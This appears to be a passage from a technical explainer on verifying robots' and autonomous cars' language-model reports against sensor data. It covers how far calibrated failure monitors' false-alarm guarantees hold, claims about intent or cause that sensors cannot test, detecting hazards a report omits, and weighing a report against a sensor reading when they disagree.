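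The number of successful attempts used to set the alarm threshold limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. Agia and colleagues had only ten for their real robot, and setting the threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees a rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. To guarantee a detection rate, developers would also need examples of the failures the robot will encounter. FIPER's guarantee doesn't apply to the simple time-varying threshold, which caught 91% of failures.

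It also stops holding when conditions change. Suppose the threshold is 10 and new lighting adds 3 points to every score. Any successful attempt that would have scored above 7 now sets off an alarm. If 6 of the original 19 attempts scored above 7, the false alarm rate rises to roughly a third.

SAFE shows this effect. It set its thresholds on familiar tasks, and on unfamiliar ones it raised more false alarms than its guarantee allowed in three of five benchmarks. *SAFECAST* (2026) retrains and recalibrates such monitors on deliberately altered conditions. This made them more reliable under changed conditions, but whether retraining or recalibration helped more depended on the policy. Neither can restore the guarantee for a change that the altered data didn't represent.

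### Claims that no sensor can test

No sensor measures intent. If a report says a pedestrian is waiting to cross, lidar can check that she is standing near the kerb and a camera may show which way she is facing, but she could be waiting for a bus. The program should accept the claims about her position and posture and mark the claim about her intention unverifiable. Rewriting the claim as a prediction, such as "she will step into the road within three seconds", makes it testable, but the result comes too late to inform the decision. Results collected over many trips can still be used to measure how reliable such reports are.

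Sensors also can't confirm causal claims. They can show that a car stopped and that a pedestrian crossed, but not that one happened because of the other. An unverifiable claim may still be true, and a driver would often be right to act on a plausible guess about intent. But the guess shouldn't be considered more credible because the claims around it were accepted.

### Hazards that the report leaves out

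Checking each claim in a report can't catch an omission. A report that reads "The traffic light is green" can pass every test even if a cyclist is about to cross the car's path. To catch omissions, the program must also list the objects that the radar, lidar and detectors have found and look for each one in the report.

A report needn't mention every parked car, so the program also has to decide which omissions matter. It can do this by dividing each object's distance by its closing speed. A cyclist 12 metres away and closing at 6 m/s is two seconds from the car and should be in the report. Lidar helps because it can show that something solid is in the lane even if no detector can identify it.

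The same approach works for a robot arm. The report "The apple is in the bowl" may be true even if the arm knocked over a glass on the way, so a sudden force that the report doesn't explain is a reason to look again.

This check fails if the sensors also miss the hazard. With the error rates from the fog example, the report and the detector would both miss it in 2.2% of cases rather than 0.5%. The area behind a parked lorry may be hidden from every sensor, so the program should record it as unobserved rather than empty.

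### When the sources disagree

A language report and a sensor reading can both be correct and still appear to conflict if they refer to different objects or moments, so a system should first check that they match. It should then weigh each source by how well it measures the quantity in question, which a majority vote doesn't do. Radar should usually outweigh a language model on speed, but it can't detect a traffic light's color.

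Suppose the report mentions a pedestrian on a crossing, and the report alone makes this 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians and gives false alarms 1% of the time finds nobody. If its errors are independent of the report's, the odds become

9 × 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.45,

which is a probability of 31%. In fog, the detector might miss half of all pedestrians, and the probability would stay at 82%. The pedestrian is less likely than not in the first case, but the car should slow down in both, because hitting someone costs far more than braking for nothing. For the same reason, Römer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm on either of FIPER's warning signs when a failure could endanger people.

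A robot arm can often settle a disagreement between a language report and a sensor by acting. If the gripper is holding a 200-gram apple according to the language report, but the motor current suggests it is empty, the arm can lift the gripper. An apple that heavy should add about 2 newtons to the load at the wrist. A gentle pull can test whether a plug is seated.

If the conflict remains, the record should keep both values, for example "camera report: stopped; radar: 8.2 m/s". Asking the language model to reconcile them in a sentence would again allow its prior to determine the answer.
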